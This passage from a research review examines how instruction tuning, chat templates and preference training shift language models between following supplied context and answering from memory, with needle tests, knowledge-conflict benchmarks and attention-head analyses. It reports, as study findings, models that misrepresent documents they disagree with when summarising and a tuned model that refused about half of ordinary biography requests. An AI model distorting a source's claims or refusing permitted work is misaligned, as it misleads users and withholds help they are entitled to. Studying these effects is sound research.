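| | SQuAD | 44.9 | 51.5 | 55.7 |

With the ordinary loss, Llama-3.1-8B improved greatly on the kind of conflict it was trained on but got worse on the other two tests, much like the model that Goyal and colleagues trained on augmented Alpaca. Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B improved on all three, so the decline isn't inevitable. Some of Qwen3-8B's gain on FaithEval probably came from writing answers in the expected form, because its word-overlap score rose much less, from 55.5 to 64.0. This version of SQuAD mixes conflicting passages with true ones, so its scores can't isolate how the training affects answers from true passages.

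*Faithfulness-QA* (2026) provides conflict data on a much larger scale, with 99,094 examples for training retrieval models. The examples were made by replacing names and other entities in SQuAD and TriviaQA with others of the same type. Training only on the altered versions would again reward answers that contradict the facts, so it would be sensible to test the model on unaltered passages as well.

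### A tension with training on known facts

Research on factual accuracy seems to favour the opposite kind of training example. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) recommend tuning a model on facts it already knows. They argue that training a model on responses containing facts it never learned properly teaches it to guess confidently.

Their best method splits each training response into separate claims and has another model write five questions about each one. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and at most two produce a contradictory one. A rewriting model then removes the unknown claims from the response.

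For Qwen3-4B, this raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%, while the average on four general benchmarks fell from 69.8 to 68.9. The model also refused 252 of 500 biography requests, up from 4, and made about half as many supported claims in total. In a separate test, Becker and colleagues kept the number of examples and refusals fixed and changed only the proportion of known claims. Training on known claims alone again gave the most accurate biographies.

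Training on responses the model already knows can improve its factual accuracy. But if such an example also includes a context that supplies the answer, it is non-context-critical, the type that Goyal and colleagues blame for the loss of reliance on context. A developer who kept only examples with familiar answers, whether or not they included a context, could therefore improve factual accuracy while training the model to rely less on the context.

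Becker and colleagues don't recommend this. Their method checks only claims that the prompt doesn't already supply, so it wouldn't remove an unfamiliar hotel price that the response takes from an itinerary. A developer could therefore combine the two approaches by keeping familiar facts in examples without a context and, in examples with one, favouring answers that the model couldn't predict.

Even then, training may make the model less likely to follow a passage. In the one-layer theory, adding a known fact without a context strengthens the pull towards the subject, and in Becker and colleagues' method, the examples without a context are almost all known facts. Their evaluation covers factual accuracy, refusals and general benchmarks but not knowledge conflicts, so it wouldn't detect this effect.

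## Chat templates and the loss of retrieval from true context

In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that most of the instruct models they tested were slightly worse than their base models at finding a sentence in a long text, and that the chat template accounted for most of the loss. The recall tests on OLMo-2, by contrast, showed a large improvement. If instruction tuning only made models favour memory in a conflict, it shouldn't affect how well they read most of the documents people give them. A hotel bill or a company's refund policy, for example, is new to the model and doesn't contradict anything it has learned.

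The markers in a chat template show where the user's turn and the assistant's response begin. They are rare in pretraining text, so a model learns what they mean mainly during instruction tuning.

### Needle tests with and without the template

Wang and colleagues measured this with needle-in-a-haystack tests. Suppose the hidden sentence, or needle, names dried mango with chili as the best snack for a night train, and the question asks for the best snack. They scored the output by its keywords:

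recall = keywords from the needle that appear in the output / all keywords from the needle

If the keywords are "dried", "mango" and "chili", the answer "dried mango" has a recall of two thirds.

Each model took 400 tests, one for each combination of 20 text lengths and 20 needle positions. The prompts told the model to use only the supplied document. In the main comparison, they also included the opening of the answer, such as "The best snack for a night train is", so the model only had to finish the sentence. The table gives average recall in percent for eight pairs of base and instruct models.

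| Model | Base | Instruct, no template | Instruct, with template | With template, no answer opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 92.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 98.9 | 96.1 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.6 | 99.9 | 96.1 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.9 | 98.2 | 95.6 | 94.8 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 100 | 99.0 | 94.1 | 93.9 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 100 | 99.3 | 84.7 | 72.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
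| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

Adding the chat template lowered recall in all eight instruct models when the opening of the answer was supplied. Three models lost less than one point, and four lost between 2.5 and 5 points. Mistral v0.3 lost almost 15 points, but that figure comes from a single prompt wording. Wang and colleagues tried four wordings for Llama-2-13B, and its loss of 4.6 points was much larger than the variation among them.

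The comparison with the base models is more mixed. Even with the template, the instruct versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did better than their base versions, so these results don't show that instruction tuning always makes retrieval worse.

### Whether the lower scores reflect worse retrieval

An instruct model might find the needle but answer in a way the scoring misses, for example by paraphrasing a keyword or using up the 50-token limit on an introduction. Supplying the opening of the answer makes this less likely, because the model has to continue with the missing words. Without the opening, Llama-2-7B lost another 6.7 points and Mistral v0.3 another 12.7. Some of these additional losses may well come from the style of the answer.

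Small changes to the test can affect recall as much as the template does. In another of the paper's tests without an answer opening, Llama-2-7B-Chat's recall was 82.6% instead of 92.5%.

Most scores are also close to 100%, which leaves little room to see an improvement and can make a loss look trivial. Llama-2-13B missed more than twice as many keywords when its score fell from 96.1% to 91.5%. A harder test might reveal a larger difference.

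Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, show that an easy test can miss a large drop in retrieval. They studied hybrid models, which use ordinary attention in only a few layers and a method that needs less computation in the rest. After they trained HypeNet-9B, a model with nine billion weights, on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, it still scored 100% on the easiest needle test, but its score on a harder one with texts of 256,000 tokens fell from 67.2% to 9.4%.

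Ordinary instruction tuning, by contrast, improved retrieval in those models. When Zhou and colleagues used the Tülu 3 data instead, HypeNet-9B's score rose from 67.2% to 78.4% on the same test and from 52.0% to 86.8% on another. At least in hybrid models, then, the effect of fine-tuning on retrieval depends heavily on the type of training data.

The template may also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to long documents. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that adding the template lowered the accuracy of all six models on a sample of 200 mathematics questions, which had no passage to search. The needle results could therefore partly reflect a general drop in accuracy caused by the chat format.

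### Why the ability seems suppressed

Without the chat template, every instruct model in the table scored within three points of its base model or beat it. Removing the template changes only the prompt, not the model's weights, so it couldn't have restored the ability to find the needle if instruction tuning had erased it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ability remains in the model but that the chat format "inhibits" it.

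Other research traces this ability to pretraining. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes retrieval heads, attention heads that pick out the needle's tokens as the model copies them into its answer. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) found that many of these heads already existed at the end of pretraining. In one model design, their average number rose from four to seven during a later training stage, and all the original heads remained. That experiment doesn't test how instruction tuning affects retrieval heads.

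Zhou and colleagues changed the weights directly and found signs that the ability had survived. After HypeNet-9B was trained on mathematics, they restored its query and key weights, which control attention, to their values from before that training and left all other weights unchanged. On one of the hard tests, the training had lowered the score from 52.0% to 22.8%, and restoring the weights raised it to 42.6%. The rest of the trained model could evidently still use the needle when attention reached it. In this case the damage was in the weights themselves, whereas Wang and colleagues recovered the ability without changing any weights.

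Leaving out the chat template is not a practical remedy, because an instruct model needs the template's markers to distinguish the user's text from its own responses. The needle results also don't show that leaving it out would help in a knowledge conflict.

### Attention to the user's text

Wang and colleagues suspected that the template draws attention away from the user's text. To check, they took the layer 15 attention head that attended most to the user's text in each of two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and measured it just before the model wrote the first keyword.

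With the chat template, a large share of the attention went to the template's markers and less went to the user's text. Attention weights add up to one, so any added markers could take attention from everything else. Wang and colleagues therefore excluded the markers from the calculation and rescaled the remaining weights. The user's text still received a smaller share than it did without the template.

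This is suggestive, but adding the template with an answer opening lowered the recall of the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, by only 0.2 points. The model still found the needle almost every time even though its head attended less to the user's text, so less attention in one head is not enough to cause a failure.

More attention to the prompt doesn't guarantee success either. He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, trained Llama-2-7B to change its attention as much as possible when they scrambled the answers to the worked examples in a prompt. Their measure of this change rose from 0.516 to 1.413, nearly its maximum. On a question-answering test, however, the model did no better with correct examples than with scrambled ones. Its attention had moved largely to formatting and other parts of the examples instead of their answers. On a simpler task with arbitrary labels, the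 same model did use the examples, and more than a model with ordinary fine-tuning did, so whether an attention measure matches behaviour can depend on the task.

### Steering attention while the model runs

Wang and colleagues also changed the attention weights directly, which is a better test of cause than observing them. Their method, attention steering, scales down attention to everything except the user's text. For attention from token x to token y:

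new attention = attention(x, y) / Z, if y is in the user's text

new attention = α × attention(x, y) / Z, for any other y

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, and Z makes the new weights add up to one. Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to the user's text and 60% to everything else. With α = 0.5, the 60% shrinks to 30%, and after rescaling the user's text receives 0.40/0.70, or 57%. Wang and colleagues applied this to one head in each layer, again choosing the one that attended most to the user's text.

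Steering improved needle retrieval but didn't help on DROP, where scores tended to fall slightly. The improvement suggests that attention affects retrieval, but it doesn't show that the template caused the original problem, because more attention to the text might help any model find a needle.

The formula also reduces attention to the response written so far, which may explain the loss on DROP. A model adding up several numbers for a DROP question may need that text. Wang and colleagues point out that the same attention heads serve several purposes, so a change that helps with one can interfere with others.

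Wang and colleagues originally offered steering as one of two remedies. In the abstract of a February 2025 revision, they mention it only as evidence for the link between attention and the loss of retrieval. In the abstract of the final NeurIPS version (2025), they omit it and present only the second remedy, which changes the training.

### Finding examples that depend on the user's text

The final abstract also traces the problem to training examples whose responses barely rely on the user's text, which is close to Goyal and colleagues' explanation for falling context reliance.

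Wang and colleagues identify the examples that do depend on the user's text with a score based on attention. For each token of the response, they take the attention head that gives the most attention to the user's text, add up that attention, and then average over the response:

score = average over response tokens of the largest share of attention that any head gives to the user's text

If the largest shares for a three-token response are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 0.7. Wang and colleagues calculated the scores on one middle layer of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-weight model that they had already instruction-tuned. They counted a response as context-dependent if its score was above 0.6.

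By this standard, such responses made up 10% of ShareGPT (a collection of conversations with ChatGPT), 18% of UltraChat and 23% of WizardLM (another instruction dataset). The shares depend heavily on the cutoff. WizardLM's share is 34% with a cutoff of 0.5 and 6% with a cutoff of 0.8.

Unlike Goyal and colleagues' filter, Wang and colleagues' score works when the passage and the question run together in one message. But it counts attention to all of the user's text, including the question. A response to a question without any passage could therefore get a high score, and a high score doesn't rule out that the model could have answered from memory.

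The share of context-dependent examples in the tuning data also doesn't predict retrieval very well. WizardLM had a larger share than UltraChat, but after ordinary tuning, Llama-2-7B had a needle recall of 73.8% with WizardLM and 98.5% with UltraChat, even though the WizardLM version was tested on shorter texts.

### Training with an indicator token

For the second remedy, Wang and colleagues added a special token, the indicator, to the requests whose responses had scored above 0.6, and left the training data otherwise unchanged. The model could then learn to associate the token with responses that draw on the user's text, and a user could add the token to a request about a document.

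They trained three base models on each of the three datasets, with and without the indicator. The table shows results for the two larger models, with the score after ordinary tuning first and the score with the indicator second. Needle recall is in percent. The SQuAD, QuAC and DROP scores measure how often the response contained the correct answer. MT-Bench scores are GPT-4's ratings, out of ten, of responses to general requests.

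| Data and model | Needle | SQuAD | QuAC | DROP | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, Llama-2-7B | 33.8 → 70.1 | 76.8 → 79.1 | 23.6 → 24.2 | 33.9 → 33.9 | 6.49 → 5.74 |
| ShareGPT, Llama-3-8B | 89.6 → 94.0 | 83.1 → 84.8 | 24.8 → 24.5 | 42.2 → 43.2 | 7.44 → 7.16 |
| UltraChat, Llama-2-7B | 98.5 → 97.3 | 83.8 → 85.8 | 24.2 → 26.1 | 37.9 → 37.6 | 5.71 → 5.81 |
| UltraChat, Llama-3-8B | 100 → 100 | 85.1 → 86.3 | 25.5 → 26.4 | 51.0 → 50.2 | 7.24 → 6.85 |
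| WizardLM, Llama-2-7B | 73.8 → 92.5 | 82.9 → 83.1 | 23.7 → 25.3 | 34.1 → 34.4 | 5.78 → 6.23 |
| WizardLM, Llama-3-8B | 98.5 → 98.7 | 88.3 → 88.5 | 24.6 → 26.0 | 46.9 → 47.9 | 7.11 → 7.53 |

The indicator raised SQuAD scores in all nine pairs of runs, including TinyLlama's, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. It raised QuAC scores in eight. Needle recall rose in six pairs, stayed at 100% in two and fell in one. DROP scores hardly changed on average.

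MT-Bench scores rose in six of the nine runs and fell in three. The run with the largest fall, from 6.49 to 5.74, also had the largest gain in needle recall. Wang and colleagues caution that the model may also learn other features of the selected examples from the token, especially if those examples are few and differ greatly from the rest.

That caution applies to the gains too. If the selected examples tend to have direct responses, the model might learn to begin with the answer when the indicator token is present. For SQuAD, QuAC and DROP, Wang and colleagues kept only the first complete sentence of each response, so a model that began with a general remark could lose credit even if it gave the right answer next. The needle tests in this comparison also left the model to write the opening of its answer. A change in style could plausibly account for gains of one or two points, though probably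 not for all of the 36-point gain in Llama-2-7B. Adding the token to randomly chosen examples, or scoring complete responses, would help to separate a change in style from better use of the context.

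## Base and instruction-tuned models given false context

The needle tests measure whether a model can find a fact that doesn't conflict with what it learned in training. In 2026, three research groups gave released base and instruct models statements that contradict common knowledge. In most cases, the instruct models followed the false statements less than the base models did.

Pandere and colleagues report the largest differences. They presented each false fact either as one sentence or as a longer passage with invented support. The table shows the contextual reliance rate, which is the share of prompts on which the model gave the answer stated in the context.

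| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, instruct | Passage, base | Passage, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.645 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

When one sentence stated the false claim, the instruct models followed it 41 to 50 percentage points less often than the base models. Refusals explain little of this gap. For Gemma-3-4B, the gap is about 436 of 870 prompts, and the instruct version gave something other than the false or remembered answer on only 48. On most of the remaining prompts in the gap, it must have switched to the remembered answer. When the passage stated the false claim, both versions followed it 88% to 100% of the time.

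The one-sentence prompt states that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then repeats the sentence but stops just before the sport. It has no question and no chat template. Base models continue text, so repeating the sentence is natural for them whatever facts their weights hold. Some of the base models' high rates may therefore reflect copying rather than trust in the context.

The passages end with a question and the start of an answer, so the two kinds of prompt differ in format as well as in length, detail and repetition. *Memory vs. Context?*, which covers 31 models and uses facts from the same dataset, partly separates these differences. A supporting passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the context's answer in every model. Unrelated prose about plant cells, inserted between the false statement and the question, raised the rate of context answers in some models and lowered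 it in others, by as much as 39 points. Length alone is therefore a poor explanation for the supporting passage's effect, though repetition of the false answer could still contribute.

### Nineteen ways to state a false belief

Du and colleagues tested 18 models with between one and 30 billion weights. Two base models had learned too few of the facts to be useful, which left seven pairs of base and instruct versions. In most pairs, the instruct version followed the false statement about as often as the base version or less often. The clear exception was Qwen3-8B, whose instruct version followed the false statement 18.1% more than its base version.

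They suggest that the general decline comes from instruction tuning, which rewards attention to instructions and examples in the prompt. Rewarding this attention would seem likely to have the opposite effect.

The wording of the false context strongly affected how persuasive it was. Averaged over 16 models, the most persuasive forms included commands to remember the false fact, appeals to an authority and sentences addressed to a child, such as "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London." The least persuasive included questions, statements about what somebody else believes and claims with "might". For Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the gap between base and instruct versions was largest on statements marked as certain or uncertain. That category includes both "definitely" and "might be", so the result doesn't show whether the instruct models had learned to discount tentative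 claims or to resist confident ones.

The base and instruct models in each pair also answered partly different questions, because the two may not know the same facts.

### Unrelated and false statements

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, scored answers against the real facts, so a lower score means the context did more damage. A typical question asks which country Tokyo is in, and the context is either a true but unrelated statement, such as "Paris is part of France", or a false one, "Tokyo is part of France". The table gives accuracy in percent, with the base model first and the instruct model second.

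| Model | No context | Unrelated true statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.0, 80.8 | 7.6, 74.3 | 29.3, 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4, 79.2 | 44.7, 73.0 | 22.4, 55.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4, 80.8 | 54.4, 81.4 | 38.1, 64.6 |

A false statement in the context lowered the score of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B by 57 points and that of the instruct version by 24. Liu and Chu also used a third kind of context, the model's own earlier answer. Averaged over all three kinds, instruction tuning reduced the loss from 25.5 points to 15.3 for Gemma, from 31.9 to 9.5 for Llama, and from 13.5 to 4.5 for Mistral.

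The base version of Gemma did far worse after a true sentence about Paris than after a false one about Tokyo. The Paris sentence doesn't mention Tokyo, so it can't have misled the model about Tokyo. More likely, the model copied the sentence or continued with similar text, as the base models in Pandere and colleagues' study may have done.

A second measurement points the same way. Liu and Chu calculated how much more probable the context sentence becomes, as a response, when it is also in the prompt:

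entrainment = average log p(token | context, question, earlier tokens) − average log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

Each average covers the tokens of the context sentence. With unrelated true statements as the context, the average was 2.11 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 2.14 for the instruct version, which means the sentence's tokens became about eight times as probable on average in both. The figures for Gemma were 2.42 and 2.32, and for Mistral 1.67 and 1.48. Tuning therefore barely changed how much the context raised these probabilities, but it prevented many of the wrong answers. This is possibly because an instruct model gives a direct answer to the question a much higher probability to begin with, so it copies the sentence less often. In that case, the improvement comes partly from better question answering, and not only from doubt about the context.

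Survey questions about values have no correct answer. On these questions, an opinion in the prompt changed the answers of Llama and Mistral less after tuning, on average, but changed Gemma's answers more.

### Different training after the same base model

The direction of the change differs between model families. *Memory vs. Context?* compares base models with their later versions on prompts that contain one sentence contradicting the model's memory, followed by a question. The table shows the change in the share of answers that came from memory, in percentage points. A positive number means the later version relied more on memory.

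| Type of fact | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Official languages | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| Athletes' sports | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| All six types | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

The Instruct and Reasoning versions of Ministral-3 moved in opposite directions on all the types shown, so the kind of post-training evidently matters more than whether a model has any. Qwen3 moved towards the context here, as Qwen3-8B did in Du and colleagues' tests, whereas the older Qwen-2.5-3B moved towards memory in Pandere and colleagues' tests.

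The prompt can matter more than the training. For Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course" caused a 95-percentage-point change in the share of answers that came from memory rather than the context. Another wording may therefore reverse the result of a comparison that uses only one.

None of these comparisons can confirm or refute the rise and fall that Goyal and colleagues found, because they include no checkpoints saved during instruction tuning. The released instruct models had also been through preference training or reinforcement learning, so even the difference between the base and instruct models can't be attributed to instruction tuning alone.

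By the end of instruction tuning, Llama2-7B scored slightly above its base version in the experiments of Goyal and colleagues, while the instruct models of Pandere and colleagues scored far below theirs. The prompts may explain part of this seeming disagreement, since an unfamiliar template could lower the base model's score in the first case and an unfinished repetition in the prompt could raise it in the second. A fair comparison would need a prompt that both versions handle equally well, and it isn't obvious that one exists.

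### The same attention heads before and after tuning

Pandere and colleagues also asked what had changed inside the models. Tuning might have made the models use a new set of attention heads, which they call rewiring, or it might have changed the influence of the heads that already resolved such conflicts, which they call gating.

They scored every head by how far a small change in its output would move the model from one answer to the other. Then they compared the ten highest-scoring heads in the base version with the ten in the instruct version:

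overlap = heads on both lists / heads on at least one list

With the one-sentence prompts, the two lists shared eight heads for Llama, an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67, and nine for Qwen and Gemma, an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82. Two random lists would rarely overlap by more than about 0.05. Pandere and colleagues had decided in advance to count anything above 0.6 as high and anything below 0.3 as low, so they classified all three families as gating. The important heads were mostly in the upper half of the network in both versions.

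The evidence about connections between parts of the network is weaker. For the 50 most important connections, the overlap was 0.61 in Llama, 0.54 in Gemma and 0.39 in Qwen. The overlap depends on how many connections are compared. It was 0.67 in every family for the top ten and between 0.35 and 0.47 for the top thousand.

Each head also received a score for its role:

role = (pull towards context − pull towards memory) / (size of the first pull + size of the second)

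A head scores +1 if it favours only the context and −1 if it favours only memory. After tuning, only two or three heads per family switched from favouring one to favouring the other. The average score changed by −0.009, +0.003 and −0.046 in the three families, so one family moved slightly towards the context. These changes are very small compared with the drop of 41 to 50 points in behaviour. But because the score is a ratio, a memory head whose pulls towards context and memory both doubled would have more influence and the same score.

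### What the ablation test adds

When Pandere and colleagues suppressed five context heads in each base model, the models followed the context far less often. This suggests that the high-scoring heads help cause the decision rather than merely accompany it. The table shows the change in the contextual reliance rate, and also covers the instruct models and the memory heads.

| Model | Context heads suppressed, base | Context heads suppressed, instruct | Memory heads suppressed, base | Memory heads suppressed, instruct |
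|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.31 | −0.10 | +0.08 | +0.04 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −0.41 | −0.12 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.83 | −0.34 | +0.10 | +0.25 |

Suppressing the context heads reduced context following by a similar proportion in the base and instruct versions of each model. The reduction was 46% in the base version of Llama and 38% in the instruct version, compared with 64% and 55% for Qwen and 95% and 92% for Gemma. The absolute drop was much smaller in the instruct models because they already relied little on the context. The similar proportions are good evidence that the same heads play much the same role in both versions.

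Pandere and colleagues also amplified the heads and tried a harsher form of suppression. All 36 results went in the direction they had predicted. They put the probability of this happening by chance at about 1 in 2^36, which is too low because the tests reuse the same heads and prompts and so aren't independent. For Llama's memory heads, the effect was no larger than the most extreme result from random heads.

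The test also does not establish why the instruct models follow the context less. If the five memory heads had simply become too strong, suppressing them should bring the instruct model back to its base rate. In Llama, suppressing them raised the rate from 0.26 to about 0.30, compared with a base rate of 0.675. Qwen rose to about 0.37 and Gemma to about 0.62, also well short of their base models. Other heads may contribute, or earlier layers may pass different information to the same heads. Earlier work cited by Pandere and colleagues places most of the changes from instruction tuning in the lower and middle layers, which would fit the second possibility. Copying activations from the base model into the instruct model, layer by layer, would help locate the change.

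All three models are small, and most of the questions are about athletes and their sports. Heads may also behave differently in other conflicts. According to *Memory vs. Context?*, earlier research on the same dataset found that context heads and memory heads can switch roles when the conflict changes only slightly.

### A single direction that controls the choice

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found a simpler way to control whether a model answers from the context or from memory. They gave a model the same false context and question twice, once with an instruction to ignore the context and once with an instruction to use only the context. The pair counted as correct only if the model gave the remembered answer in the first case and the context's answer in the second. After fine-tuning on this task, the instruct version of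 Llama-3.1-8B got about 90% or more of the pairs right.

They then looked for the place where the network represents the instruction. A model's state at a given layer is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Minder and colleagues searched layer 16 for a single direction in that space, u, such that changing the state along u would switch the answer. To use it, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value by hand:

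new state = old state − (the part of it along u) + c × u

Setting c to 6 should make the model answer from the context, and setting it to −6 should make it answer from memory, with the rest of the state unchanged. This worked on 83% of pairs, compared with 95% when the fine-tuned model received the instruction in words.

The same direction also worked in models without the fine-tuning. In the ordinary instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, it produced the right answers on 73% of pairs, clearly more than written instructions did. In the base version, it failed completely without examples in the prompt, but with ten examples it did better than in the fine-tuned model. The base model probably needed the examples to learn that it should answer a question. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

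This agrees with the idea that pretraining already builds the mechanism for choosing between the two sources. The order of the layers in Llama-3.1-8B also fits, since layers 12 to 16 seem to encode which source to use and layers from about 24 onwards bring in the answer. If the heads studied by Pandere and colleagues help bring in the answer, ordinary instruction tuning could change their behaviour by shifting the value they receive along this direction. This is a guess, because nobody has yet tracked that value during instruction tuning. The control works better when the model can copy the answer from the context than when it has to reason from it.

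### The case for rejecting false context

Pandere and colleagues regard the instruct models' behaviour as good calibration. The sentence about Messi is false and unsupported, so a model that relies on what it learned in training gives the better answer.

A calculation shows why the amount of support might matter. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to Kabul being the capital of Afghanistan and 5% to Herat, and its context then includes a bare statement that the capital is Herat. If people are ten times as likely to write this when it is true as when it is false, the odds for Herat become 10 to 19, a probability of 34%. If a detailed report is a hundred times as likely when true, the odds become 100 to 19, a probability of 84%. A well-calibrated model could therefore answer Kabul after the bare statement and Herat after the report, which is roughly what the instruct models did.

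There is also plenty of evidence that too much trust does harm. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, define situated faithfulness as the ability to answer correctly whether the context is right or wrong. They measure it as the average of two accuracies:

situated faithfulness = (accuracy with true contexts + accuracy with false contexts) / 2

GPT-4o answered 90.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly without a context, 96.0% with a true context, and 23.3% with a false one. Over six datasets, it averaged 53.9% with one true and one false context per question, compared with 70.8% with no context. The prompt had told it to use the context, so some of the errors came from following that instruction.

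Warning a model that its context might be wrong can improve its accuracy with false contexts without greatly reducing its accuracy with true ones. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini this warning and placed the context after the question, its accuracy on TriviaQA with false contexts rose from 12.3% to 48.0%, while its accuracy with true contexts stayed at about 96%. On another dataset, the warning raised accuracy by 40 points with false contexts and lowered it by almost seven points with true ones.

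Tests with real documents give this side its strongest support. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* tested cases where the model had a wrong answer in memory and the document had the correct one, the reverse of the usual conflict. Three instruct models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. If tuned models reject unsupported falsehoods but still accept corrections, their scepticism looks like an improvement.

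### The case for following the text

The first weakness in the calibration argument is that Pandere and colleagues tested only false statements. They write that the instruct models reject false context more and do not ignore true context, but a general shift towards relying on memory would have produced the same results. Distinguishing between these explanations would require giving the models short, true corrections of things they remember wrongly. A company might well supply such a correction, for example one sentence stating a new refund period. Pandere and colleagues recognise that the same scepticism could be a liability with brief but legitimate updates.

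The models also seem to respond more to a passage's style than to its evidence. One false passage says that Tokyo is the capital of Russia and that the Russian government's website confirms it. Anyone can write that, so it is weak evidence against such a well-known fact, yet the instruct models followed passages of this kind almost every time. Passages that address the model as if it were a child were also among the most persuasive, although that style does not make a claim about France any more credible.

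In the study of real documents, models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it also appeared in the document. In one case, the document named Coldplay as the main act at a Super Bowl and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model kept its original answer, Beyoncé. Adding the wrong answer after the words "Unrelated text" made Llama2-7B keep it on 12.0% of SQuAD items, up from 0.4%. Pandere and colleagues cite this bias as consistent with their own finding, but in this study the remembered answer was wrong, so keeping it was an error. The study's low failure rates may be slight underestimates, because it counted an answer as kept only if the model repeated it exactly. About a fifth of the answers were wrong in some other way, and a few of those could be the old answer in different words.

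A deeper objection to situated faithfulness is that the user may not have asked for the truth. Minder and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main argument of a newspaper opinion piece. That user wants what the article claims, including any errors. If the same user then asks for criticisms, the model should draw on knowledge from its training. Situated faithfulness counts the false answer as wrong in both cases, so a model that corrected the article in its summary could score well despite failing the task.

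Calibration can't explain the altered sayings in CF_Quotes either, because an instruction to end a phrase with "heavy" contains no claim about the world that the model could reject as false. Goyal and colleagues also found that explicitly asking Llama2-7B to answer only from the context did not stop the decline, even though a user who asks for this has already chosen the context over what the model learned in training.

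### Judging the answer by the request

The two sides disagree partly because they used different prompts. Pandere and colleagues never told their models which source to use, so a remembered answer to one of their prompts is at least defensible. The same applies to most of the statements used by Du and colleagues, and Liu and Chu counted the real fact as correct. Lower reliance on the context in these tests does not prove that a model is at fault. In the tests by Goyal and colleagues with CF_Quotes and with the explicit request, however, the model failed to do what the user had plainly asked.

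It is less certain how often current models fail in this way. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models express structured data, whether true or false, as sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. On a scale from 1 to 5, texts based on false data scored only 0.05 lower for faithfulness than texts based on true data. The researchers had expected a stronger effect, and found that a poorly chosen judge model would have exaggerated it. The input often concerned local Czech and Slovak facts, which models know only in part, so the models' competing memories may have been weak. Still, the result suggests that a clear task can keep a model close to its input even when the input is wrong.

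Some developers now handle requests for true answers separately from requests to follow the supplied text. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the model's output during generation, with a mode for each kind of request. In the first mode, the method raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on one set of false contexts by 65.4 points. In the second, the score measures agreement with the context, even where the context is false. A method that always discounted the context would do well in the first mode but badly in the second.

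Minder and colleagues' paired test applies the same standard to a single model by asking it to answer each conflict both from the text and from memory. A model that always used the same source would score zero. The ordinary instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, told in words which source to use, got fewer than 73% of the pairs right. Thus a model newer than those in Goyal and colleagues' study could not reliably switch sources on request, though the score doesn't show which of the two instructions it failed to follow.

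## Preference training and the reporting of disputed sources

The dispute over whether a model should reject false context mostly doesn't apply to summarising, because the task is to report what the document claims. If a document recommends that infants sleep on their stomachs, the summary may add a separate warning, but it shouldn't say that the document recommends the opposite.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how well models summarise documents that the models disagree with. For four models, they ran the test after instruction tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning.

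### One document with two claims

The test uses 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair report a large study by several institutions, and they differ only in the study's conclusion. In the confirming version, the conclusion agrees with what the model presumably believes, for example that the integral of x³ is x⁴/4 + C. In the opposing version, the study concludes that the integral is x⁴ + C.

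Of the pairs, 386 are about safety topics (misinformation on health and science, or social stereotypes), 248 are about plain facts and mathematics, and 306 are about contested questions in politics, history and science.

Zahraei and colleagues had 22 models and training checkpoints summarise every document in one sentence. A separate model, Qwen-2.5 32B, then compared each summary with its document and counted it as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. Its verdicts matched the majority view of five human annotators on all 100 outputs checked, but those outputs came from only one model.

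The main measure is the FaithGap:

FaithGap = share of confirming documents summarised faithfully − share of opposing documents summarised faithfully

After DPO, Tulu-3 8B summarised 96.2% of the confirming documents and 70.1% of the opposing ones faithfully, so its FaithGap was 26.1 percentage points. Of the 940 pairs, 276 had a faithful summary only for the confirming document and 31 only for the opposing one, which gives the same gap, (276 − 31)/940 = 0.261. A model that is generally poor at summarising would do badly on both versions and could have a gap of zero.

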